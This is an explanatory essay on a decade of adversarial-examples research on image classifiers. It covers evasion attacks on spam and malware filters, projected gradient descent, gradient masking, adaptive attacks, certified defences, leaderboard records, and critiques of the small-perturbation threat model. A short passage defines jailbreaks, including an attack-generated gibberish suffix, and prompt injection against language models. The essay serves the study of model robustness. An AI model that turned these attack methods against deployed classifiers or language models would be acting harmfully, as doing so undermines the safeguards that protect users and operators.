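# Did adversarial examples research fail, or was the problem hard? How robustness researchers judge their first decade

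## What were researchers trying to achieve?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately designed to make a machine-learning model err. In most of the research, it is a photograph whose pixels have been changed so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the model, which labeled the original correctly, labels the changed version as something else. Since 2013 researchers have written thousands of papers on making image classifiers (programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories) withstand such changes. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) cites a conservative estimate of more than 8,000 papers by 2024. The problem is still unsolved, and the people who worked on it disagree about why.

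### From spam filters to neural networks

The idea predates the surge of papers. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's history, trace it to 2004 and 2005, when Dalvi and colleagues, and then Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few words could get a spam email past a filter. The filters they studied were linear, meaning that they gave each word a weight, added up the weights of the words in an email, and classified the email as spam if the total was above zero.

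In *Wild Patterns*, a keynote talk that reuses the survey's title, Biggio (2025) shows how a spammer can evade a filter that scores emails by adding up the weights of their words. An email promises that a certain stock will start the year with a bang. "Start" has a weight of +2, and "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year" have +1 each, so the email scores +6 and the filter blocks it. The spammer then writes "st4rt" and "b4ng", which the filter does not recognise, and the score drops to +3. Adding "campus", which has a weight of −4, lowers it to −1. The email gets through, and its reader sees the same advertisement.

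For some years researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers, whose scores are not simple sums, would be harder to fool. Šrndić and Laskov reported in 2013 that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files worked on only 0.025% of the files, and they credited the nonlinearity. Biggio's group suspected that the low success rate was due to the attack instead. Biggio and Roli recall that the group asked what would happen if someone designed the attack for a nonlinear classifier, and saw that they could use an existing tool from calculus, the gradient of the classifier's score. The gradient measures how fast the score changes as each feature of the input changes, so an attacker can use it to choose which features to alter.

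*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first presented in 2013) tested attacks on malware detectors using 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The detectors counted keywords in each file. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal tends to corrupt a PDF. Five to ten additions were nearly always enough to get past a linear detector. The attack at first failed against a small neural network, because the network's score was almost flat around many of the malicious files and the gradient didn't show which changes would help. It succeeded after the researchers added a term that drew each file towards the typical harmless ones.

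Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made the other discovery of 2013 while studying what deep networks (networks with many layers of simple computing units) had learned from their training images. They were not thinking about attackers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), they described searching for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a wrong label of their choosing. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected the search to alter the object or its background visibly. Instead, the changes were almost imperceptible. By altering a range of ordinary pictures this way, they made AlexNet, then a leading image-recognition network, label every one an ostrich. They named the altered pictures "adversarial examples".

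Two of their experiments made the effect hard to dismiss as a quirk. In the first, a classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right after random noise had made them barely legible to people, but deliberately chosen changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. The second showed that networks with no training images in common shared some blind spots. They split 60,000 training digits into halves and trained separate networks on each. When they computed changes to fool a network trained on one half and enlarged them somewhat, a network trained on the other half misclassified 43% of the digits, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same strength.

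### The attacker's problem

To compare defences, researchers had to agree on how much the attacker may change an input. A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and one threat model came to dominate the field. It treats a picture as a list of numbers, x, with a correct label, y. A photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so x has 3,072 numbers. The attacker adds a second list of the same length, δ, and a norm measures how large δ is. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attacker's budget, ε, is the largest size allowed for δ. All inputs within distance ε of x form the ℓp ball around x, where p stands for the choice of norm.

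Within these rules the attacker's task is a short piece of mathematics, which Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, identify as the common core of dozens of defence papers:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖p ≤ ε

L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Engineers train a network by adjusting its weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of pictures. An attacker leaves the weights unchanged and alters the picture to raise the loss.

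Attackers usually do this by gradient descent on the input, which keeps the name of the training method even though the attacker is raising the loss. The attacker starts from a random point in the ball, computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, and moves every value a little in the direction that raises the loss. If the result is outside the ball, the attacker moves it to the nearest permitted point. The attacker then recomputes the gradient and takes another step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this procedure, projected gradient descent, the field's standard attack. On CIFAR-10 they allowed each colour value to move by at most 8 on its scale of 0 to 255, and their hardest test took 20 steps of size 2.

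The method finds a high point of the loss, but not necessarily the highest, so a failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. To check how much this mattered, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on each of several images. The high points they found were far apart but had nearly equal loss, so they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

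Why should such small changes matter at all? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that needs only multiplication. Take a linear classifier on 3,072 pixel values, scaled to run from 0 to 1, that calls a picture a cat if its score is positive and a dog if it is negative. Let the weights have a typical size of 0.01 and let ε be 8/255, about 0.031. The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by 0.031 and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change shifts the score by only about 0.0003, but all 3,072 shifts go the same way:

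0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

A picture that scored +0.5 as a cat now scores −0.46 as a dog, a shift of 0.96, though no pixel value has changed by more than about 3% of its range. If changes of the same size had gone up or down at random, they would mostly have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.017. The difference between the two shifts is greater for larger pictures, because the deliberate shift grows with the number of pixel values and the random one only with its square root.

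Goodfellow and colleagues saw the effect in a real linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of its range, though the digits were still legible. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train. This simple account explains a good deal, but a decade after the discovery Mangal and colleagues still judged a full understanding out of reach.

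### Attacks, defences and the score

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. Granting the attacker this much knowledge is in keeping with security engineering, where engineers have long assumed that a system's design will leak. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply the same principle to defences and add that testers should use adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the particular defence being tested. A standard attack can fail even when adversarial examples still exist, because some defences flatten or scramble the gradients that the attack follows. Researchers call this gradient masking. The neural network in the 2013 PDF experiments had shown the same symptom, although nobody had meant it as a defence.

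Most defences that researchers still take seriously belong to one of two families. Adversarial training builds the attack into the training. At each round the engineer attacks the current model, collects the altered pictures, and trains the model to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues write it as one problem inside another:

minimise, over the model's weights, the average of [ the largest L(x + δ, y) with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε ]

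The inner part is the attacker's problem again, and the outer part is ordinary training. The weakness is that engineers can solve the inner part only approximately, so the model learns to resist the attacks they find.

A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given input x, the model gives the same answer everywhere in the ball of radius ε around x. No attack within that radius can change the answer, including attacks nobody has thought of. The proof covers only that input, and it doesn't show that the answer is correct. A model that calls a cat a dog throughout the ball would also earn a certificate, so researchers who report certified results usually count the test inputs on which the model is both correct and certified.

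Researchers compared defences by their robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under every attack tried within the budget. Suppose a model correctly labels all ten pictures in a test set. One attack fools it on pictures 1, 2 and 3, and another on pictures 3, 4 and 5. The model scores 70% against either attack alone, but its robust accuracy is 50% because an attacker can choose whichever attack works on each picture.

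The score can therefore only fall as attacks improve. One CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, 56.1% after a single-step attack, and 45.8% after a 20-step attack. If someone had then proved that the model would classify a hypothetical 30% of the pictures correctly under any attack in the ball, its true robustness would have been between 30% and 45.8%. Only better attacks or better proofs could have narrowed that range.

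Later work on language models, the systems behind chatbots, introduced two more terms. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce output its developer trained it to refuse. Mangal and colleagues show a jailbreak that uses a gibberish suffix generated by an attack algorithm, and they class it as an adversarial example. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a language model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from its user's task.

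### Three aims under one score

Researchers pursued three aims, often in the same paper. Mądry and colleagues, for example, begin by discussing self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection, and a few lines later say that models' failures show they are not learning the underlying concepts robustly.

Most papers put security against real attackers first among their aims. An attacker wants a malicious file to pass as harmless, or a banned picture to pass a filter, and the defender wants to stop them. The value of a defense depends on what the attacker would actually do, so a proof about an ℓp ball helps the defender only to the extent that the attacker has reason to stay inside it.

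Worst-case reliability can be a goal even when no one is attacking the system. Ordinary testing is unlikely to distinguish a system that fails once in a billion uses from one that never fails. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the fault. A deliberate search can find failures that random trials miss, and if a determined adversary cannot make the system fail, chance is unlikely to do so either. The adversary here is a testing tool, and its usefulness depends on whether the changes it is allowed to make cover the conditions the system will meet.

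Szegedy and colleagues started from the third aim, understanding how networks learn. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a Potemkin village because they are convincing on natural pictures but fail on unusual inputs. Carlini and colleagues list a related reason for the research, to measure how far machine learning still is from human abilities. If the aim is understanding, a good explanation would count as success even if it protected nothing, and an effective defence would be a disappointment if nobody could explain why it worked.

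The value of a five-point rise in robust accuracy depends on the aim. It may be worthless for security, improve reliability on one narrow set of inputs, and add nothing to understanding. Researchers with different aims settled on the ℓp ball mainly because it was convenient. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, recall that it was meant in the 2014 paper as a toy problem, simplified so that researchers could measure progress easily, in the hope that a solution would carry over to other settings.

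### Four possible verdicts

Researchers have since reached four main judgments about the work, and we would expect the record to look different depending on which is right.

The field may have worked on the wrong problem. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that defence papers had mostly studied abstract games unconnected to any specific security concern. If so, we would expect real attackers to use other methods, models that resist the small changes studied in those papers to fail on other changes, and deployed systems to remain about as vulnerable as before despite better robustness scores.

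The field may have used the wrong methods. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences with well-known tools and concluded that the problem with evaluations was "methodological rather than technical". On this view, a competent outsider should be able to overturn many published claims with existing tools, and defences should start to withstand attacks once their designers learn to test them properly.

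If the problem is simply hard, progress should stall even where the threat model is simple, the testing is sound and researchers have put in a lot of effort. Ideally, theorems would also show how much more data or computing power robustness requires, or how much it reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Progress may instead have been slow but real. In that case, robust accuracy under the strongest available attacks should rise over the years, the gains should hold up against later attacks, and certified results should improve too. Mangal and colleagues point to certified defences, which began on toy datasets and have since reached ImageNet, a collection of full-sized photographs.

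These four verdicts can all be true, and one person may hold several. On one slide of the 2025 keynote, Biggio expressed some part of all four. He described the field as one of toy problems with clear mathematics, said that progress was still small after more than twenty years, and gave the difficulty of reliable evaluation as a reason. When a problem is hard, researchers are tempted to simplify it, and many of their defences fail. Some of those failed defences will look like successes to a tester who stops too early.

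The two verdicts differ on whether better testing would have made classifiers much more robust. Suppose every defence since 2014 had faced a competent adaptive attack before publication. If faulty methods were the main obstacle, classifiers would be much more robust today. If the problem is hard, the field would have published far fewer false claims, but classifiers would be about as robust as they are now.

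## How much robustness did a decade of work produce?

Researchers who disagree about the decade mostly cite the same scores. The longest consistent series is on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who run it, write in the *RobustBench* documentation that more than 3,000 papers had often left it unclear which defences worked. They test every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. They lower a model's score if someone finds a stronger attack, so the scores of old models reflect attacks invented after them.

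This table tracks record robustness on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who can change each colour value by up to 8/255 (the ℓ∞ norm). As on the leaderboard, some dates are for conferences and others for preprints.

| Date | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2018 (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Mid-2019 | 87.1% | 54.9% |
| Late 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
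| October 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| March 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| Mid-2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Late 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| Mid-2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

An ordinary network on the same leaderboard labels 94.8% of the unaltered pictures correctly and, under attack, none of them. In 2018 an attacker could make the best model mislabel about half of the pictures it had originally labelled correctly. By 2024 that share had fallen to about one in five, mostly because of larger networks and more training data, including 300 million synthetic pictures for the latest record. The early gains have also lasted. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% accuracy under their own 20-step attack, and better attacks developed in the years since have lowered that figure by less than two points.

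*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers, gives a higher record of 75.3%, for a model built with a technique called MeanSparse. That is the model's score under AutoAttack alone. A stronger attack lowers it to 73.1%, slightly below the score of the model that MeanSparse was meant to improve.

The record has stood since mid-2024, and Bunzel found no entries on the leaderboard from after that year. Perhaps nobody has done better, but the leaderboard depends on researchers submitting their models, and they may have stopped.

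### ImageNet and the cost in ordinary accuracy

On ImageNet researchers usually test with half the budget, 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Date | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| Late 2020 | 68.5% | 38.1% |
| September 2022 | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| February 2023 | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| December 2023 | 78.6% | 59.7% |

The ImageNet record doubled in a little over four years. Between late 2020 and February 2023 it rose by 21 points, while the CIFAR-10 record hardly moved. Part of this rise was probably catching up. Bunzel counts 30 robust ImageNet models on the leaderboard, none of them from 2021, against 98 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, which has small images like CIFAR-10 but a hundred categories, the best model reaches only 42.7% accuracy at 8/255 and 75.2% on unaltered images.

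Bunzel mainly examines how much accuracy robust models lose on unaltered pictures. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.7% on these pictures, while the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5%, so the robust models make more than ten times as many mistakes. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models average 77.9%, and the best ordinary one gets 91%. These comparisons are a little unfair to robust models, which often use older designs. When Bunzel matches each CIFAR-10 model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average gap over the whole leaderboard shrinks from 12 points to 7.6. The loss has also shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet models averaged 62.6% on unaltered pictures in 2019 and 77.4% in 2024.

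### What researchers can prove

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model gets right with a proof that no change within a set budget would alter its answer. Its history is harder to put in one table because the results use different norms, budgets and kinds of proof.

One kind of proof relies on a limit to how fast the network's score can change. Suppose a network chooses between two classes by the sign of its score f, and f can change by at most K, called a Lipschitz constant, for each unit of distance that the input moves. Then no change smaller than |f|/K can flip the answer. With K = 1 and a score of 0.6, the picture is safe out to a distance of 0.6. A small K is hard to find. Multiplying the limits for the separate layers gives a valid K, but if each of ten layers might double a distance, the product is 1,024 and the certified distance falls to about 0.0006.

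Designers get round this with layers that preserve distances, but for years they could do so only in small networks. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) noted that the best results of this kind were limited to small images such as those in CIFAR-10, and showed how to certify larger and deeper models. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) then described networks with one to two billion parameters, where most earlier systems had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, their certified accuracy was up to 8 points higher than that of previous Lipschitz models at an ℓ2 budget of 1, and larger models still outperformed smaller ones.

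The other approach, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote. If the vote is lopsided enough, no small change to the picture can overturn it. This guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. It also takes a lot of computation, and Mangal and colleagues note that researchers typically test it on 1% of ImageNet's validation pictures. The largest jump came in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), where Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues cleaned the noisy copies with an existing diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, and passed the results to an existing classifier. Without any further training, they certified 71% of ImageNet pictures at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with a previous best of 57% by any method.

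The 71% looks better than the 59.7% that the best ImageNet model reaches under attack, but the budgets are very different. An ImageNet picture at the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If an attacker spreads an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 evenly over them, each can move by

0.5 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0013

or about a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. The ℓ∞ attacker may move every value by four steps. The ℓ2 attacker can instead spend everything on a few pixels, which the ℓ∞ rules forbid, so neither result implies the other.

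Certified accuracy in the ℓ∞ norm has risen much less. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, RobustBench lists a model from 2020 with 32.2% certified accuracy. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists later results at the same budget. The best is 35.3%, from a model that classifies only 52% of unaltered pictures correctly. Interval bound propagation, a method from 2018, does equally well. The best published figure is somewhat higher, because the 2025 list includes Lipschitz methods only for ℓ2 budgets, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes those methods as the clear leaders at 8/255.

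Better proofs would hardly raise the certified accuracy of the models in that list. The model certified at 35.3% scores 35.7% under attack, so the proof already captures nearly all of its robustness. Training a network to make its robustness easier to prove seems to produce a weaker network. The trade-off is milder at 2/255, a quarter of the budget, where certified accuracy is 62.7% and accuracy on unaltered images is 79.8%.

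Some of the reported gains in this area may also owe more to tuning than to new ideas. *CTBench*, a 2025 benchmark, retrained the main methods under equal conditions and found that almost all of them beat their published scores, by margins about as large as the gaps between methods. The experiments have also stayed small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses a seven-layer network, and its most demanding test is TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 1/255.

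### How many papers it took

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, described the field's output as "over nine thousand papers in ten years" in a talk to AI alignment researchers (*Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini 2024). For years he kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples, which reached 13,697 entries. Waseda University (2026) hosts a continuation that covers preprints since 15 September 2025 and had added 2,806 by 1 September 2026.

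A linear classifier chooses the new entries. It counts the words in each paper, giving more weight to words that are rare across papers, and uses what it learned from Carlini's list to estimate the probability that the paper belongs. Papers that score 40% or more go on the list. Given one paper from Carlini's original list and one from outside it, the classifier scores the listed paper higher 99.8% of the time.

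That figure measures agreement with the old list, which covers much more than image classifiers. The 226 papers from August 2026 include work on prompt injection, poisoned training data, and hiding which websites a user of the Tor anonymity network visits. The 40% threshold also lets in papers that, by the program's own estimate, are more likely not to belong.

Many of the nine thousand papers propose attacks or study other systems rather than trying to raise the CIFAR-10 score. RobustBench accepts only some of the defences that are proposed. It normally excludes models that use randomness or run an optimisation each time they classify a picture, because such features often merely mask gradients. The leaderboard has 98 CIFAR-10 models, about one for every hundred papers in Carlini's count. Some of the missing defences had already failed under attack. So although the totals are good evidence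 of how much attention the field attracted, they are a poor measure of how much work each point of robust accuracy required.

### A plateau, or a slower climb?

In the 2024 talk, Carlini showed a plot of the best CIFAR-10 accuracy over time, measured with AutoAttack. Carlini had been fairly optimistic in 2020 because the gains looked roughly linear and seemed on track to reach about 90% by 2024, but said that instead "we plateaued."

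We can check the projection against the leaderboard. Because a percentage cannot exceed 100, Carlini plotted the scores on a logit scale, which tracks the odds. The odds here are the number of pictures a model gets right under attack for each one it gets wrong. The best model's odds rose from 0.79 in spring 2018 to 1.93 in October 2020, or about 43% a year. At that pace the record would have reached 88% by mid-2024. It reached 73.7%, or odds of 2.80, so the odds had grown about 10% a year since October 2020. Measured from the 2017 preprint by Mądry and colleagues, early growth was slower, at about 31% a year, but still three times the later rate.

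Progress on CIFAR-10 therefore slowed considerably but did not stop. It plateaued in 2021 and 2022, when nothing on the leaderboard beat the record of March 2021, and it may have plateaued again since 2024. Between those periods, the record rose by 7 points. On ImageNet, the fastest gains came after the date at which Carlini's curve bends.

Mangal and colleagues call certified defences on ImageNet "significant progress". The evidence supports this for the ℓ2 norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, where most of the contest between attacks and defences has taken place, certified training is still mostly confined to small images or very small perturbations. Four of Mangal's co-authors, Hu, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, helped build the Lipschitz systems that reached ImageNet, so they know the work well and have a stake in it.

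The two readings are less opposed than they look, and Carlini has held both. In the 2022 slides for *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini asked whether the field had made zero progress and answered "Obviously not", for two reasons. Researchers had become very good at evaluating defences, if they tried hard, and certified robustness had reached ImageNet, the result that surprised Carlini most. Carlini was about to publish the 71% result. Two years later, Carlini warned alignment researchers in a talk that if they repeated the field's mistakes, "you'll end up in ten years with having nothing to show for it". Taken literally, that contradicts the earlier answer. Carlini also described "very limited progress" in the same talk, which fits the numbers better.

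### Is image generation a fair yardstick?

Whether 73.7% is disappointing depends on what one expected, and Carlini has repeatedly compared progress on robustness with progress in image generation. In the 2019 keynote *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini showed pictures made by the first generative adversarial networks, in 2014, next to the far better ones of 2017. Carlini then showed two results on adversarial examples, from 2013 and 2019, and called those six years of progress "less impressive". Another talk from that year, *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning*, makes the same comparison with generated human faces. Carlini's 2022 slides update the comparison with a generated picture of a corgi in sunglasses and a beach hat, riding a bike in Times Square, and use a sad face for progress on robustness.

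Both fields worked with deep networks over the same years, so slow progress in deep learning generally can't explain the slow progress in robustness.

The slides are a misleading measure of how much robustness improved, though. They show what image generators can produce, but for robustness they show attacks. A successful attack in 2022 looks much like one in 2013, however much the share of attacks that succeed has changed. A pair of pictures therefore could not have shown the improvement in 2019, the year of the first two talks, when the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 59.5%, compared with zero for an ordinary network.

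People also judge the two kinds of system by different standards. They judge a generator by its typical pictures, or even its best ones, and will accept discarding four bad pictures to get a good one, but they judge a robust classifier by how it handles the worst input an attacker can find. A generated face that convinced people in 2017 is also just as convincing now, whereas a better attack may have since reduced a 2017 defence's score to zero.

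Carlini's 2022 slides include a second comparison, with symmetric-key cryptography, in which sender and receiver share a secret key. This comparison avoids the objection because ciphers face determined attackers too. According to the slides, the field had AES, a standard cipher that is "basically perfect", in under six years. Robustness researchers had spent longer and were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break. This is a better match, but cipher designers have an advantage because they choose the function they have to defend and can add rounds of scrambling until attacks fail. A classifier has to agree with people about what is in a picture, and nobody can write that function down. The slower progress on robustness may therefore be due more to the difficulty of the problem than to the people working on it.

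A good part of the later progress in robustness came from image generation, a field that advanced faster. The 71% certified result depends on a diffusion model, and the 2022 slides include a joke about six years of robustness research losing to one. The CIFAR-10 records of 2023 and 2024 used tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic training images.

In the 2019 keynote, Carlini also proposed measuring progress by how much researchers learn instead of by robustness. The slides list defences from four conferences between 2016 and 2018, all broken or mostly broken, and give a lesson for each conference, beginning with gradient masking. They show only question marks for 2019. Carlini concluded that the field had learned a lot, but less than one might have hoped, even by this more generous standard.

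### Who calls the progress steady?

Few researchers explicitly describe the progress as steady, so readers largely have to assemble the case for slow, real progress from leaderboards. Researchers who are positive tend to point to a particular result or line of work, as Mangal and colleagues do with certification. Bunzel, who writes about the trade-offs of robustness, says that recent robust models have come closer to ordinary ones in accuracy but that the gap is still substantial. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, who designed AutoAttack, and Zico Kolter, a co-author of the 71% result, have contributed as much as anyone to the figures in this section, but they have contributed mainly measurements and methods to the argument.

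Biggio, who judged in a 2025 keynote that progress had been small after more than twenty years, also reported a large gain outside image classification. The gain was in a web firewall that looks for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website's form. Adding machine learning to the firewall's hand-written rules raised detection from 60% to more than 95%. Training it to resist disguised attacks raised its robustness against them from 40% to more than 90%. Biggio suggests that securing a model on its own may help where inputs have few dimensions and attackers have little freedom. A disguised database command must still run, which rules out most changes an attacker might make, whereas someone altering a photograph within an ℓp ball can change every pixel at once.

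## Did the standard threat model match any real attack?

In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues treated adversarial examples as a serious security threat and concluded that most papers proposing defences had not. They argued that researchers who say a defence makes a system safer should be able to describe a plausible attacker's goals and abilities. A rough sketch of one motivating example would be enough.

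They then found that well over fifty defence papers used the ℓp threat model and gave the attacker a starting picture drawn at random from the data. Under these standard rules, the attacker cannot choose the picture and must keep the change too small for anyone to see.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attackers would need to make a change that nobody could detect, and found no compelling example. Attackers often gain from being hard to notice, since they can deny what they did or repeat the attack for longer. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change may still succeed with a visible one, or with a different picture. They therefore concluded that the defences addressed no specific security concern.

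The argument's weak point is that it relies on five people failing to find a real example in 2018. That doesn't prove that none exists, and they acknowledged that one might emerge.

### Five kinds of attacker

To show what they had looked for, Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit.

| Type of input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | A given input, changed so that nobody can tell | None found |
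| Content-preserving | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Pirates crop a pay-per-view broadcast, or re-film it from a television, to get past copyright filters |
| Non-suspicious | Anything that seems genuine to a person | Innocent-sounding audio that gives a voice assistant a command |
| Content-constrained | Anything that carries a required payload | Spammers draw their advertisements as images; malware authors disguise working programs |
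| Unconstrained | Anything at all | A thief unlocks a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The types differ mainly in what the people around the system will tolerate. Viewers of a pirated boxing match want the pirate to succeed, so they accept a cropped picture. Image spam has no original to compare it with, because the spammer makes the picture from scratch. Nobody is watching the attack on the stolen phone.

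The voice assistant is the least convincing example. Researchers had shown that they could hide commands in sound, but Gilmer and colleagues admitted that the attack makes sense only if someone is in the room and the device doesn't confirm the order aloud. An attacker who doesn't mind the device announcing an unauthorised purchase has little reason to disguise the request.

### Knocking over the stop sign

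Defence papers sometimes mentioned real systems, most often self-driving cars. In the usual example, an attacker makes small changes to a stop sign so that a car misreads it and crashes. Gilmer and colleagues asked whether an attacker who wanted to cause a crash would choose this method.

Fooling a car with a subtle change to a sign takes a lot of effort and expertise. The change has to work on the model inside the car, which may differ from the one the attacker studied, and keep working as the light and viewing angle change. Knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it needs no machine learning and works regardless of the model, light or viewing angle. Even the best-known experiment on physical signs, by Evtimov and colleagues, used conspicuous changes.

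Carmakers have to deal with missing and misleading signs anyway. Wind blows signs down, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and people wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. A car that can safely cross a junction with a missing sign is also much less vulnerable to an altered one, whereas a classifier that resists tiny changes doesn't help when the sign has blown down.

The argument is strongest against an attacker who wants one crash. An attacker who wants many might prefer to alter the sign, because a road crew will soon put a fallen one back up. Gilmer and colleagues had already granted this advantage of stealth. It gives the attacker a reason to be discreet, but it doesn't require the change to be invisible.

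Their other examples were similar. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines gains little by making a computer misread the number plate, because a person can review the photograph. A clear spray that overexposes the plate would stop the reviewer from reading it too. A forger who tricks a cash machine into reading a larger sum on a cheque still has to fool the bank teller who looks at it later.

In their survey *Adversarial Examples*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) accepted this reasoning about cost. They added that usually no one supervises the model and that the model can't distinguish large changes from small ones, so they saw little reason for a security paper to require small changes. They thought small changes mattered for robustness to ordinary conditions such as sensor wear.

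### What ℓp distance misses

Even if an attacker had to escape notice, the ℓp ball would describe that attacker's options badly. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel, which people barely notice but which can be a large change in ℓp distance.

Take a picture of 32 × 32 pixels whose left half is black and whose right half is white, and move everything one pixel to the right. One column of 32 pixels turns from white to black. With three colour values per pixel, 96 values change by their full range of 255 steps. The usual ℓ∞ budget allows 8 steps, so this shift exceeds it about 32 times over. In the ℓ2 norm, on a scale of 0 to 1, the shift measures

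√96 ≈ 9.8

while moving every value in the picture by 8/255 comes to only

(8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.7

Most photographs have softer edges than this, but Gilmer and colleagues note that the shift is large in any ℓp norm for most images.

Sufficiently small ℓp changes are invisible, but so are many larger ones, such as the one-pixel shift. A budget big enough to include that shift also allows changes that anyone would spot, because pictures at the same ℓ2 distance from an original can range from nearly identical to obviously spoiled. What people notice also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to look for differences.

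Gilmer and colleagues tested how well robustness to small changes protects against an attacker who can make obvious ones. They took the model that Mądry and colleagues had trained on handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. When they altered only background pixels, leaving the digit easy to read, the model's accuracy fell to zero. A simpler attack, which used no knowledge of the model, drew a line across the image at a random angle and typically found an error within six tries. Both attacks exceed the ℓ∞ budget, so they don't contradict what Mądry and colleagues claimed, but they show that the model's robustness gives little protection against an attacker who only has to keep the digit legible.

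Another problem is that the standard rules let an attacker submit the random starting picture unchanged and hope the model gets it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and many defences make it easier because they lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. By Bunzel's figures for CIFAR-10, an attacker submitting unaltered pictures would need about 16 tries on average to fool one of the ten most robust models, and about 200 to fool the best ordinary classifier.

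### A critique from inside the field

Ian Goodfellow had co-written the 2013 and 2014 papers, so this criticism of how the field had developed came partly from one of its founders. He did not agree with all of it, and the paper records his disagreements.

On the test set attack, Goodfellow argued that the number of errors a model makes matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and reuse them on other models. How much ordinary accuracy to give up should depend on how often an attacker is likely to be present. In one of the paper's comparisons, a defended model beat an undefended one only if attackers using the assumed method were present at least 7.1% of the time. This is a useful correction, because the model that is most accurate on ordinary pictures isn't always the safest. But the calculation needs an estimate of how often real attackers would use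 that method, and defence papers rarely gave one.

The critique applies only to papers that claim to improve security. Gilmer and colleagues exempt work on how models generalise or on imitating biological vision, and suggest that researchers present defences against small changes as contributions to machine learning. Goodfellow added that such work could be useful basic research and might help security later. The exemption doesn't rule out the common reply that resisting small changes is a minimum requirement whoever the attacker is.

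In the 2022 slides, Carlini still asked "Who even is the adversary here?" and called for more attacks and defences on practical systems. By then researchers had proposed at least one system where the standard rules seemed to fit, and others followed.

### Advertisements that ad blockers cannot see

Most ad blockers recognise advertisements by a page's code and web addresses, so publishers keep changing the code to evade them. Perceptual ad blockers use the page's visible content instead. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) attacked seven image classifiers for this task, including one modelled on Sentinel, an unreleased project that searched screenshots for advertisements.

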